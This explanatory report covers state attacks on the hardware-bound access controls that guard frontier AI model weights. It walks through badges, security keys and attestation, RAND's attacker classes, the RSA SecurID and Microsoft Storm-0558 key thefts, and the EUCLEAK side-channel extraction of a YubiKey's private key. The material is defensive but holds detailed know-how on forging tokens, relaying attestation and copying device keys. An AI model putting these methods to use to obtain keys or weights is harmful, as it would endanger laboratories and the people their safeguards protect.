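# Attacks by states on the hardware-bound access controls that protect frontier AI model weights

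## How hardware-bound access works and what a state attacker can bring

A hardware-bound access control grants access only on proof that a particular physical device, holding a secret key, is taking part. Staff badges can work this way, as do security keys (the small devices that people plug into a laptop to log in) and server chips that sign a statement of their own identity and of the code they are running. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, use such controls to guard their model weights. A spy can phish a password from another continent, but a key that never leaves its chip should be useless to anyone without the chip. A state can do more than most attackers to defeat this protection: it can send people to the building, intercept the chip on its way from the factory, or spend years on a single target. It may also find an insider to help, since many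 people in a large laboratory hold a genuine badge and key.

### What the controls protect

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. For a frontier model, they fill terabytes of storage. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, singles out weights because they combine the results of everything else that goes into a model: computing time, training data and improvements in method. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids those costs, but to run a stolen copy still needs to know the model's architecture, which the weights may partly reveal, and needs enough computing power to generate text, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

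Nobody can undo such a theft. A company can cancel a badge or password because a door or server checks it at every use, but a copied weight file runs on the thief's own machines without further permission from anyone. The thief can use it free of the developer's restrictions and monitoring, and can easily copy it again. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports on Meta's language model in 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

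Developers can encrypt weights on disk and in transit, which makes a stolen file worthless without its key, but the weights must normally be decrypted when the model runs. To produce a single word, an accelerator (a specialised chip, usually a GPU) multiplies the numbers that represent the input by billions of weights and adds up the products, and its circuits give the right sum only if they use the real values. During training, the machine must write the weights as well as read them, because it adjusts them slightly after every batch of data. Cryptographers have methods for calculating on encrypted numbers, but so far they are too slow for models of this size.

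The weights have to be unencrypted somewhere in the machine while it is using them. For this reason, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the strongest states, calls for tamper protection around the accelerator's compute cores and memory. The controls upstream of that memory determine which people and machines may reach it.

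### From the door to the accelerator

A researcher who wants to fine-tune a frontier model (train it a little further on new data) passes through controls in roughly the following order. The details vary by company, and not every company has every control described here.

At the entrance, the researcher holds a badge to a reader. The reader sends a modern badge a random number, and the badge's chip replies with a value computed from that number and its own secret key. Many older cards transmit the same fixed number each time, so anyone who records it can make a duplicate. RAND cites researchers who forged hotel keycards that used older radio technology, of a kind fitted to millions of rooms. With either type, the reader confirms only that a card is present, and tying the card to a person takes a guard, a camera or a PIN. The weights are sometimes near the door. According to the talk *Security*,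 published by the research organisation FAR.AI, they are mainly in data centres, but some researchers' laptops still hold copies.

At the desk, the researcher logs in by typing a password, then plugging in a security key and touching it. The key signs a challenge from the login server. Security professionals call this phishing-resistant authentication, and RAND asks for it from the second of its five security levels upward. After a successful login, the server issues a piece of data called a session token. Until the token expires, the researcher's browser presents it as proof of the login, and the security key is no longer needed.

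The company's network also checks that the laptop belongs to the company. The laptop has a machine identity, which consists of a private key in a security chip on its mainboard and a certificate from the employer. RAND's third level includes 802.1X, a standard under which a network port blocks ordinary traffic from a machine until the machine has authenticated. Servers in the data centre identify themselves to one another in a similar way as they pass the researcher's job along. For sensitive operations, a company may also require dual authorisation, in which a second authorised person approves the job before it starts.

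The last step is attestation. The weights arrive at the server encrypted, and a separate key-management service holds the key that unlocks them. Before releasing the key, the service requires a signed report from the server's chips identifying them and the code they have loaded. The report comes from the root of trust, the component whose key and first code everything else in the machine relies on. If the report passes the service's checks, the service sends the key into a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates code and data even from the machine's owner. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, a post on the software company's research blog, describes how the weights then reach the GPU. The main processor encrypts them before they cross the connection to the GPU, which decrypts them into an isolated region of its memory only after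 its own secure components have verified the environment. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the security of its weights and the privacy of its users' data as its two main reasons for adopting such a scheme.

Each of these checks leaves something in place after it ends, such as a person inside the building, a session token, or a decryption key in a server's memory, and an attacker can target that instead of the check. The checks also pass on little information. An attestation report, for example, identifies a chip and its code but not which employee requested the job or why.

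### Challenge and response

The four controls share one basic exchange, which engineers call challenge and response.

1. The verifier, which may be a door reader, a login server or a key-management service, draws a fresh random number called a nonce and sends it to the device.
2. The device joins the nonce to a piece of context and signs the two together with its private key. For a security key the context is the name of the site asking for the login. For attestation it is a measurement, a short fingerprint of the code that the machine has loaded.
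3. The verifier checks the signature against the device's public key. It also checks that the nonce is the one it has just sent and that the site name or measurement is one it accepts.
4. If the verifier has never met this public key before, it follows a chain of certificates from the key up to an authority that it already relies on.

The device uses its private key sk to sign the nonce N followed by the context c, and returns the signature s = Sign(sk, N ‖ c). The verifier accepts only if Verify(pk, N ‖ c, s) is true, where pk is the public key, which anyone may know. Computing s without sk should be infeasible. For the 256-bit elliptic-curve keys common in security keys, the best published method needs about 2¹²⁸ steps on a conventional computer, far more than any state's computers can perform.

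The nonce keeps an attacker from reusing recorded answers. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so if an eavesdropper has stored a billion old answers, the chance that one of them fits the next challenge is about 3 in 10³⁰.

The context also protects against phishing. Suppose an employee follows a link to a convincing copy of the company's login page, and the criminals behind it pass along a genuine nonce from the real server. The employee's browser supplies the name of the site it is connected to, so the signature covers the wrong name and the real server rejects it. (In practice the exchange fails sooner, because a security key uses a different key pair for each site and has none for the fake one.) One-time codes that people type in lack this protection, because the criminals can take a code entered on the fake page and use it on the real one.

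For attestation, the measurement must cover everything that has run since the machine started, including the code that loads other code. Machines do this with a running hash. A hash function H turns any input into a short fingerprint, and before each program starts, the root of trust updates its record M by the rule M_new = H(M_old ‖ H(program)). Later programs can add to the record but cannot return it to an earlier value without restarting the machine. Altering even one early program therefore changes the final value, which then does not match any measurement on the verifier's approved list.

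The verifier must also know whose key made the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given device. The chip's maker signs a certificate for each chip, typically with an intermediate key. It signs the intermediate key's certificate with a root key, which it guards more closely. A verifier needs to store only the maker's public root key. It checks the chip's signature with the chip's public key, the chip's certificate with the intermediate public key, and the intermediate certificate with the public root key. It should also check that none of these certificates has been revoked.

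Certificate chains let a company verify a million chips it has never seen, but the damage from a stolen key depends on the key's place in the chain. A stolen device key lets an attacker impersonate one device until someone notices and revokes the key, while a stolen intermediate or root key lets the attacker certify any number of devices that never existed. Websites prove their identity through a similar system, and RAND's account of it includes the 2011 breach of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. The false certificates that followed exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians, none of whom had lost a key of their own.

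When an employee enrols a security key, the login server normally stores its public key and looks it up at each login, so a certificate chain matters only at enrolment, if the company checks one at all. Badge systems often use a secret shared between the card and the system instead of public keys. Many compute each card's secret from a single master key and the card's serial number, so anyone who obtains the master key can compute the secret of every card in the building.

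### What each attack has to break

When a verifier accepts an answer, it relies on four assumptions: that only this device could have signed the answer, that the answer is fresh, that the device answering is the one in front of the verifier, and that the device is what its maker says it is. An attacker needs to break only one of these assumptions, and each can fail in a different way.

**Spoofing** defeats the guarantee that only the device can sign. The attacker passes the check as another person or device, using a key they stole from wherever it was on file, copied out of the chip, or computed by exploiting a mathematical flaw. A mobile phone's SIM card, for example, holds a secret key that identifies the subscriber. The original algorithm for GSM networks, COMP128-1, was meant to keep that key hidden however often it ran, but RAND recounts that attackers could work out the key by running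 the algorithm repeatedly.

Spoofing is easier because hardware-bound controls protect a very large set of weights with a very small key. Many experts think it isn't feasible to leak a whole set of weights through a side channel, meaning the faint traces that a working chip leaves in its power use, radio emissions or timing, because such channels carry too little data. At one bit per second, leaking a terabyte would take about 250,000 years, while leaking a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes. RAND makes the same point without these figures, and cites an experiment in which researchers extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment.

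In a **replay** attack, the attacker breaks freshness by getting an old but once valid message accepted again. A nonce prevents this during the exchange itself but does not protect the session that follows. A session token copied from a browser may work on another machine for as long as the session lasts, since the server does not check for the security key again. Encrypted memory can also be replayed if the processor keeps no record of which version is current. Someone who controls the memory chips can then put back old encrypted contents, and the processor will decrypt them without an error.

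In a **relay**, an impostor passes the verifier's challenge to a real device somewhere else and passes the device's answer back. The signature is genuine, the nonce is fresh and the certificate chain is valid, so steps 1 to 4 all succeed. The site name stops a relay through a fake login page, but a badge reader has no equivalent, and an attestation report shows only that some genuine chip produced it, not which rack the chip is in. In principle, the verifier could limit how far away the device can be by timing the answer. If the answer takes time T and the device needs time t to compute it, the device is at most c(T − t)/2 away, where c is the speed of light. If T − t is one microsecond, that limit is 150 metres. But small chips need milliseconds to sign, and the time varies. A detour through optical fibre to a device 1,000 kilometres away adds about 10 milliseconds, which can be lost in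 that variation.

A **substituted component** is a part that someone has swapped, altered or counterfeited, before or after delivery, and that passes as the one the buyer ordered. A crude counterfeit has no valid certificate, so it fails any check for one. Altering a genuine part is more promising for an attacker, because the certificate covers the origin of a key and not the condition of the circuit board around it. An attacker might add an interposer, a board between the processor and its memory that can read or alter the traffic, and leave the processor's key and certificate untouched. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, consider robust protection against tampering by attackers up to and including states essential for AI chips that governments or companies want to rely on. But Thiergart and colleagues note that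 commercial threat models for AI accelerators exclude physical attacks.

Some attacks break none of the four promises, because the hardware can only confirm that the right device took part. A bribed employee uses a real badge and a real key on site. A helpdesk that restores access for people who have lost their security key may accept far weaker proof than the key, which is why RAND's highest level rules out key recovery altogether.

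### How RAND ranks attackers and defences

Whether any of this is practical depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacking operations into five classes by people, time, money and starting position, and pairs each with a security level meant to stop it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research ideas, reprints the definitions unchanged.

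| Operation class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 likely stops most moderate-effort or untargeted professional attacks |
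| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, legitimate access | SL3 likely stops syndicates and insiders |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from varied professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 likely stops most such operations |
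| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades, state resources | SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most such operations |

Each class includes the capacities of those below it. OC3 includes insiders, so a defender who plans for OC4 or OC5 has to assume that the state may also have an insider. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the few operations that the most capable states care about most.

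These levels have become a common vocabulary. The main goal of *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a paper on catching stolen weights as they leave a server, is to move from SL3 to SL4. Its method would lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. The levels are imprecise, and RAND itself presents them as a rough tool for calibration. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that RAND gives budgets in dollars but never attaches a probability to the word "likely". The definition of SL5 is looser still, since it rests on what a defender could plausibly claim. RAND's view of SL5 has also changed. In 2024 it called SL5 impossible for the time being, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that purpose-built SL5 facilities for running finished models are possible today if their software is fixed,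 their connectivity limited and physical access to them restricted.

RAND based its 2024 scheme mainly on interviews. The methods chapter lists 32 experts (the conclusion gives 31): 6 security specialists from government, 6 from the security industry, 8 information-security staff and 6 other senior staff from frontier AI companies, 4 independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and 2 specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published sources, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from stolen passwords to military takeover. It included a vector if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that had never become public.

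The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. In a press release for the study, RAND (2024) put the odds of exploiting a flaw in a model's machine-learning software at under 20 percent for an amateur and over 80 percent for the most capable state. Those odds are for an average technology company with SL1 defences, plus whatever specific defence the vector is meant to overcome, and not for a laboratory that has spent heavily on security. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND describes the results as a conceptual centre of mass and not an average.

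The experts largely agreed about digital attacks, including attacks on access control, but disagreed about physical access, supply chains and side channels. They also disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about less capable attackers. The scores therefore deserve the least weight for state attacks on the chip itself.

### The four vectors against access control

One of the nine categories, "undermining the access control system itself", contains four vectors that show how the promised protections fail at scale.

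- **Encryption or authentication vulnerabilities.** The attacker finds a flaw in the scheme itself and forges what it should make unforgeable. In 2012 investigators discovered that a long-running operation had forged a Microsoft-signed certificate by exploiting MD5, an ageing hash function for which attackers could construct two different documents with the same fingerprint. RAND expects only a few states to be capable of breaking foundational encryption. Taking over an authority that issues credentials is the more common route.
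- **Intentional backdoors in algorithms, protocols or products.** Someone plants the flaw in advance. An export version of TETRA, a radio encryption standard that police forces use across the world, limited keys to 32 bits from 1995, and the public learned of it only in 2023. That leaves some 4.3 billion possible keys, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all.
- **Code vulnerabilities.** Here the attacker ignores the cryptography and alters the program around it, for example so that it stores users' keys, draws predictable random numbers, or looks the same to everyone while checking nothing.
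- **Access to secret material that undermines a protocol.** The attacker steals a key on which the whole system relies and which may not even belong to the victim. DigiNotar is a case of this.

RAND's list of attack vectors doesn't name relay or replay, though its discussion of stolen credentials covers a related technique, in which an attacker sits between user and server and captures what passes. The list emphasises forging and stealing, for an economic reason. A way to forge credentials is very expensive to acquire, but RAND estimates that its owner could easily use it 10,000 times a year. The main constraint is the owner's fear of discovery, because each use adds to the chance that somebody notices. The cost of breaking a defence once is therefore a poor measure of its strength against a state that already maintains the tools, since each further target costs that state much less than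 the first.

### The adversary in the SL5 draft

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that wants frontier laboratories to have the option of SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and using access that a state has developed over decades. These figures come from RAND's definition of OC5, so they are not an independent estimate. The draft adds a motive, since its main use case is a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose models a rival state would want to possess or deny to others.

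A state attacker's access and stock of tools matter more than its $1 billion budget. Spread over 1,000 people and four years, that budget comes to $250,000 per person per year, much of which would go on pay and running costs. RAND distinguishes an attacker with 2 zero-days, flaws that the vendor does not yet know about, from one with 50, because the larger stock can defeat monitoring software and modest layers of defence one after another. It also points to a Chinese law that requires people who find such flaws to report them to the state before they tell the company responsible. RAND warns that the public record understates what states can do, because many of its interviewees from national security said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

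RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50% chance of defeating each layer, two layers let through one attempt in four and eight let through one in 256. This calculation holds only if the layers are independent. A badge system, a login server and an accelerator can look separate but depend on keys from the same supplier, so an attacker who holds that supplier's master key faces fewer layers than the defender has counted.

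## Stolen master secrets: RSA SecurID in 2011 and Microsoft's signing key in 2023

A supplier's master key can undo the defences of many customers at once, and spies have exploited this weakness at two of the largest suppliers of login technology. In 2011 intruders at RSA, an American security company, stole the secrets inside its login tokens. In 2023 Microsoft discovered that a group linked to the Chinese government was signing its own session tokens with one of Microsoft's keys. Each theft let the attackers impersonate a very large number of users without touching any device the users carried.

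### How a SecurID token computes its code

RSA's SecurID token is a fob with a small screen. It has no connection to the computer, so the login server cannot send it a nonce, and the time of day takes the nonce's place. Each token holds a seed, a secret number of its own. Lecture slides from Boston University give the calculation as

code = H(seed, time, serial number)

where H is a function that nobody should be able to run backwards. The user reads six digits off the screen and types them in with a password. Ladkin (2021), in *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, describes codes that change every 60 seconds or so. The login server holds a copy of the seed, does the same calculation and compares the results.

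A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, and a code read over the user's shoulder soon expires. Neither protection stops someone who has the seed, because they can compute the right code for any moment on an ordinary computer. The security company Sophos judged that exposure of the algorithm would probably do little harm, but that exposure of a seed could let an outsider duplicate the codes. The token was only partly bound to its hardware, because the customer's server also needed a copy of the seed to check the codes.

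RSA's own network was a third place where the seeds were held. A manufacturer has to know each seed long enough to load it into the fob and give the customer the matching copy, but RSA also kept the seeds afterwards. Wired's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* describes a single, well-protected server that the company called the "seed warehouse". Retained copies are useful when customers lose their own, but keeping them put the secrets of unrelated organisations in one building. As of 2009, RSA had about 40 million tokens in use at more than 25,000 organisations, along with 250 million copies of a software version for phones, according to eWEEK's *RSA warns SecurID customers of data breach*. *Security firm falls prey to breach*, a news report from the time, names customers including the bank Wells Fargo, the French education ministry and the arms manufacturer Lockheed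 Martin.

### What the thieves took from RSA

The attack began with a phishing e-mail titled "Recruitment Plan 2011". A spam filter moved it to the junk folder, according to the Boston University slides, but this did not stop the attack. The intruders needed no physical access to RSA or any of its customers.

RSA did not publicly explain what it had lost. Outsiders thought the thieves might have taken the seeds themselves, the source code, or a master key from which RSA generated seeds. Customers had to decide whether to keep relying on their tokens without knowing which had been stolen. The later accounts agree that the thieves got the seeds. Ladkin bases this on Wired's interviews with people whose ten-year confidentiality agreements had expired. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) also says the seeds were stolen. The board,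 a US government panel of officials and industry experts, investigated the Microsoft case and looked back at earlier ones.

To log in with a stolen seed, the thief also needed the user's password and had to know which token belonged to that user. A state that can phish a security company can usually phish a password too. SecurID was meant to protect people whose passwords had already leaked, but after the theft it no longer protected them against whoever held the seeds.

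It is less certain that anyone used the seeds. According to *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach*, a Pixel Envy blog post about the Wired article, the US National Security Agency and Lockheed Martin claimed that Chinese intelligence agencies had used the seeds to get into American defence contractors. RSA acknowledged at the time that its breach might have been responsible, but former RSA executives now dispute the connection, citing a lack of evidence. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because a code computed from a stolen seed is identical to the one on the fob, so a server log shows an ordinary login either way.

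The attribution to China has better support, though it too rests on evidence the public cannot inspect. Ladkin names a Chinese state actor without qualification. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google's threat analysts linked at least one entity tied to the 2023 Microsoft intruders to the group behind the RSA theft. If that is right, people connected to the same group targeted central login secrets in both 2011 and 2023.

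Recovery from such a theft is slow because the stolen seeds are stored in tokens that customers carry. Restoring a token's protection requires a new seed, and a sealed fob must be replaced to get one. Each new fob must then be delivered to the right person and registered on the right server. With tens of millions of tokens in use, the thief still has working copies of many seeds until the replacement is finished.

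### How one Microsoft key opened corporate mailboxes

Microsoft's login system has no shared seeds. When a user logs in, the company's identity service writes a short statement m, which names the user, the system that vouches for the user (the issuer), the application and an expiry time. It signs this statement with a private signing key sk and gives the browser a session token made up of m and the signature s = Sign(sk, m). The browser presents the token to the mail service, which should accept it only if two things are true:

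1. Verify(pk, m, s) holds for some public key pk on the service's list of trusted keys.
2. The issuer that owns pk has authority over the account named in m.

The mail service never receives the password or the security key, and in Microsoft's design it did not check with the identity service that the token had been issued there. Anyone with sk could therefore sign a statement naming any user and skip the login.

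Microsoft ran separate systems for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail, and for the accounts of companies and governments. Each had its own signing keys, and a consumer key should not have given access to a government mailbox. At customers' request, Microsoft published the public keys of both systems at a single address, and its mail systems began to use this common list in 2022. Microsoft (2023) explained that the mail developers wrongly assumed the company's software libraries performed the complete validation, so they did not add a check of issuer and scope. The mail systems therefore accepted the signature on a token signed with a consumer key, without verifying that the key was valid for a company or government account.

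Microsoft called the group that exploited this error Storm-0558 and now tracks it as Antique Typhoon. The group had a consumer signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. TechTarget's *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks* reported the puzzlement when Microsoft described the key as inactive, since nobody should be able to forge anything with an inactive key. To retire a signing key fully, the identity service has to stop signing with it and every application has to stop accepting it. Storm-0558 could use the key as long as some application still accepted it.

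The group could use the key and the validation error together to read essentially any mailbox worldwide in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted e-mail service. The Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. They included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador in Beijing, Nicholas Burns. The intruders had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

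The group chose to open less than it could have. Microsoft believes the group weighed the information it wanted against the odds of detection, which fits RAND's view that fear of discovery is the main limit on anyone who can forge credentials. The key could also have opened other applications that relied on Microsoft's logins, but Microsoft is confident from its logs that the group used it only for mail.

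None of the victims' devices had failed. Microsoft initially advised that the group was probably stealing session tokens from phones, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, but the theory proved wrong. The FBI told Don Bacon, a congressman whose personal mail the group had read, that his devices were secure and that he had done nothing wrong. Even a perfect security key would not have protected the victims, because the forged tokens indicated that they had already logged in.

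### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 the department's security staff saw anomalies in access to its mail, and the next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The rule compared which applications were opening mailboxes with the usual pattern. It depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. American investigators later concluded that Storm-0558 could not have read the mail without leaving entries in this log. For an AI laboratory, the equivalent would be a log of every read of the weights, kept separately from the login system, because an attacker using a forged session looks normal at login but still has to read the weights.

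Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. Almost immediately, it saw Storm-0558 turn to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggested that the group had no other key of similar power. Invalidation also made the intrusion easier to trace, because Microsoft's own systems had stopped using the key and any further signature made with it had to come from the intruders. Revoking one signing key is quicker than replacing millions of fobs, but someone must first know that the key has been stolen.

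Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, among them a malicious insider at the key's creation and a quantum computer able to break its cryptography. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, in which a signing system crashed in April 2021, a snapshot of its memory included the key, and the snapshot was moved to a network where Storm-0558 controlled an engineer's account. In November 2023 Microsoft told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had not found any snapshot containing the key. It corrected the public account in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Its leading hypothesis was still that an operational error had let the key leave the secure environment and that the group had reached it through the engineer's account.

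If the group did take the consumer key in 2021, it would not yet have opened corporate mail, because the mail systems did not adopt the common list of keys until 2022. That change, made by Microsoft, would have made the stolen key far more valuable. A defender who considers only what a stolen key can open today may therefore underestimate what it will open next year.

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It gave seven grounds, including a series of avoidable errors, Microsoft's failure to detect the theft of the key on its own, and its delay in correcting its public account. Several of the errors had kept a key from 2016 valid. Microsoft had automated the replacement of signing keys in its corporate system but replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped replacing those in 2021 after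 a replacement contributed to a major outage. It had no alert for ageing keys. Regular replacement would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023, and correct validation would have confined the damage to consumer accounts. Other large cloud providers already had controls that could have blocked or exposed the forgeries. Google, for instance, records many of its tokens when it issues them, so it can recognise one it never issued.

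### Keeping the signing key in hardware

Microsoft's main remedy has been the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates a private key internally and uses it on request but is designed never to release it. If the stolen key had been in an HSM, a crash of the surrounding software could not have copied it into a memory snapshot.

According to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*, Microsoft announced in its 2024 report that it now used its managed HSM service to generate, store and automatically replace the signing keys for both consumer and corporate accounts. By April 2025 it had also moved the consumer signing service, the software that decides what to sign, into confidential virtual machines, which run inside a trusted execution environment. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) presents these changes as mitigations for the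 routes that the company suspects Storm-0558 used. Because Microsoft does not know how it lost the key, it cannot be sure that the changes block the route the attackers took.

Microsoft's own later figures show the work nearly finished on the corporate side. In its summary of the November 2025 report, the company said that about 95% of the virtual machines that sign for corporate accounts ran on confidential computing. Standard software libraries checked more than 94% of corporate security tokens within Microsoft, up from 90% in April. These checks address the error that let a consumer key open corporate mail. Microsoft also reported that a high share of critical tokens were checked against a record of what the identity service had issued, which is called stateful validation. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) also covers the Azure Integrated HSM, a module built into its cloud servers.

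Public-key devices, such as modern security keys, protect well against a theft like the one from SecurID. The login server holds only their public keys, so a thief who copies its whole database cannot log in as anyone. Microsoft's system also used public-key cryptography throughout, but a single central private key signed the session tokens that proved each login, so whoever stole it could forge them. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports phishing-resistant login on 99.97% of the company's pairs of users and devices, which is excellent protection against phishing but would not stop a forged session token. Hardware makers hold central secrets too, and attackers have taken attestation keys from processors.

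An HSM changes what an intruder can do with a central key but does not remove the danger. It signs what an authorised program submits and cannot verify that a real employee has just logged in. An intruder who takes over the signing service can therefore use the module to produce a valid signature on a false statement. Running the service in a confidential virtual machine makes it harder to take over from the host, but offers little protection against flaws in the service's own code.

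Keeping a signing key in a hardware module limits how long an attacker can use it. A copied key works anywhere until every application stops accepting it. If an intruder can only request signatures, and applications refuse tokens valid for longer than T, the forgeries stop working at most T after the intruder loses access to the module. Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network from April to August 2021. If the keys had been in hardware and the group had reached the signing service in those months (Microsoft found no evidence that it did), it could have forged sessions until it lost access and for a short time afterwards, but it could not have kept the key and begun reading mail in May 2023.

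The Board recommended several measures besides secure storage. The table shows how each would affect a thief with a copied key and an intruder who can only ask a module to sign.

| Measure | Against a thief with a copied key | Against an intruder who can request signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Key kept in an HSM | Prevents the copying, if the module holds | The module signs until the intruder loses access |
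| Automatic replacement, for example monthly | The copy expires within about a month | Little effect, since the intruder can use the new key as well |
| Record of every token issued | Applications reject tokens that are not on record | Works only if the intruder cannot also create the record |
| Separate key for each customer | One theft exposes one customer | Limits the damage if the intruder can reach only some keys |
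| Hidden marker in genuine tokens | May reveal a forger who leaves it out | No help if the signing service adds the marker itself |

Most of the measures are weaker against an intruder who can request signatures. The best defense is a separate system that compares signatures with logins and raises an alarm when a signature has no matching login. The comparison needs records from two systems that the same intruder does not control.

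The Board accepts that traditional HSMs may not be practical at some scales, and Microsoft has more than a billion customers. The problem is much easier for an AI laboratory. If 5,000 employees each needed 50 new session tokens a day, the laboratory's signing service would produce about three signatures a second, well within the capacity of an ordinary HSM. The laboratory could also record every signature and replace its keys every few weeks.

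That holds for a laboratory that signs its own tokens. One that buys its login service from a cloud provider depends on the provider's signing key and on how carefully the provider checks tokens. Even if the laboratory's own security keys and laptops are flawless, a theft at the provider could let a stranger log in as any of its staff. The laboratory can limit the damage by requiring anyone who accesses the weights to also provide proof from a key that the provider does not hold.

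## Keys copied or computed: EUCLEAK, ROCA and the encryption warnings of December 2026

A key that the provider does not hold protects the weights only while it stays inside its device. Security keys and laptop security chips usually store their private keys in a secure element, a small microcontroller designed to keep them secret even if an attacker has the device. Researchers have twice shown serious failures in secure elements from Infineon, one of the largest makers, based in Germany. In 2017 Czech and Slovak researchers computed private keys from public ones without touching a device, and in 2024 a French researcher copied a private key out of a security key by measuring its electromagnetic emissions. Others have extracted attestation keys from server processors by monitoring their memory traffic. In December 2026 the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in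 some of the cryptography now in use. It did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether device keys are at risk.

### How a signing chip gives away its key

Most security keys sign login challenges with ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. The chip holds a private key d. For each signature it takes a fingerprint h of the message, draws a new secret random number k, and uses k to compute a public value r. It then calculates

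s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N

where N is a fixed public number and "mod N" means keeping only the remainder after division by N. The signature is the pair (r, s). An eavesdropper knows everything in this equation except k and d. Anyone who learns k for even one signature can rearrange it to get the private key:

d = r⁻¹(k·s − h) mod N

Cryptographers call k a nonce too, but unlike the nonce in a login challenge it has to stay secret.

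The weak point was the calculation of k⁻¹, the number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k and divided by N. Infineon's software used a version of Euclid's algorithm, which divides N by k, then k by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is 1. The number of divisions and the time each one takes depend on k. If N were 101, k = 50 would take one division and k = 62 would take six. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that the separate divisions were visible in the signal from a small probe held over the chip, and that their timing revealed enough to reconstruct the number being inverted.

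Infineon had tried to prevent this by having its chips multiply k by a random mask m before inverting it, so the signal revealed only m·k. But the mask was only 32 bits long, which leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, and a known mathematical shortcut reduces the search to roughly 65,000 steps. Infineon's remedy is a mask as long as k, so knowing m·k no longer helps.

Roche could not choose or read the private keys in his target, a YubiKey 5Ci made by Yubico, so he practised on a smart card with a similar chip, on which he could load his own keys. The card also used Euclid's algorithm to verify signatures. Verification involves no secrets, so Infineon had left out the mask, and Roche could match each pattern in the signal to a number he already knew. He then recorded 200 signatures from the YubiKey and selected the six that looked easiest to analyse. He recovered the private key from five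 of them. The project took two years, with long pauses, and he gave it up in the summer of 2023 before returning to it.

The flaw had existed for 14 years. In that time, Infineon's chips and software passed about 80 evaluations at the upper levels of Common Criteria, the most stringent certification scheme for such devices. A certificate means skilled evaluators tried to break a chip and failed, which gives a buyer less assurance against a state that can keep trying for years.

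### What copying a security key takes

An attacker needs the security key and, if the service asks for one, the victim's password. Recording the 200 signatures took about five minutes. Roche estimates that the owner would be without the key for less than an hour, including the time to open and close the case, but he did not work out how to close it convincingly. He cut open two new YubiKeys within minutes, and the one whose case he split in half still worked but was visibly damaged. The analysis took about 24 hours, most of it spent sorting patterns by hand, and he thinks software could reduce this to under an hour. In a 2021 attack on an older Google security key, he and his colleagues needed the device for about ten hours.

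Roche estimates that his basic equipment costs about €10,000. For the YubiKey he used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, though he is confident that a cheaper one would have been enough. Either sum is well within the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for a crime syndicate. A state could easily get the equipment, but getting access to a key would be harder, because someone has to take the right person's key and return it unnoticed. However, many people at a large laboratory have access to the weights, so the state can target any of them who leaves a key in a hotel room.

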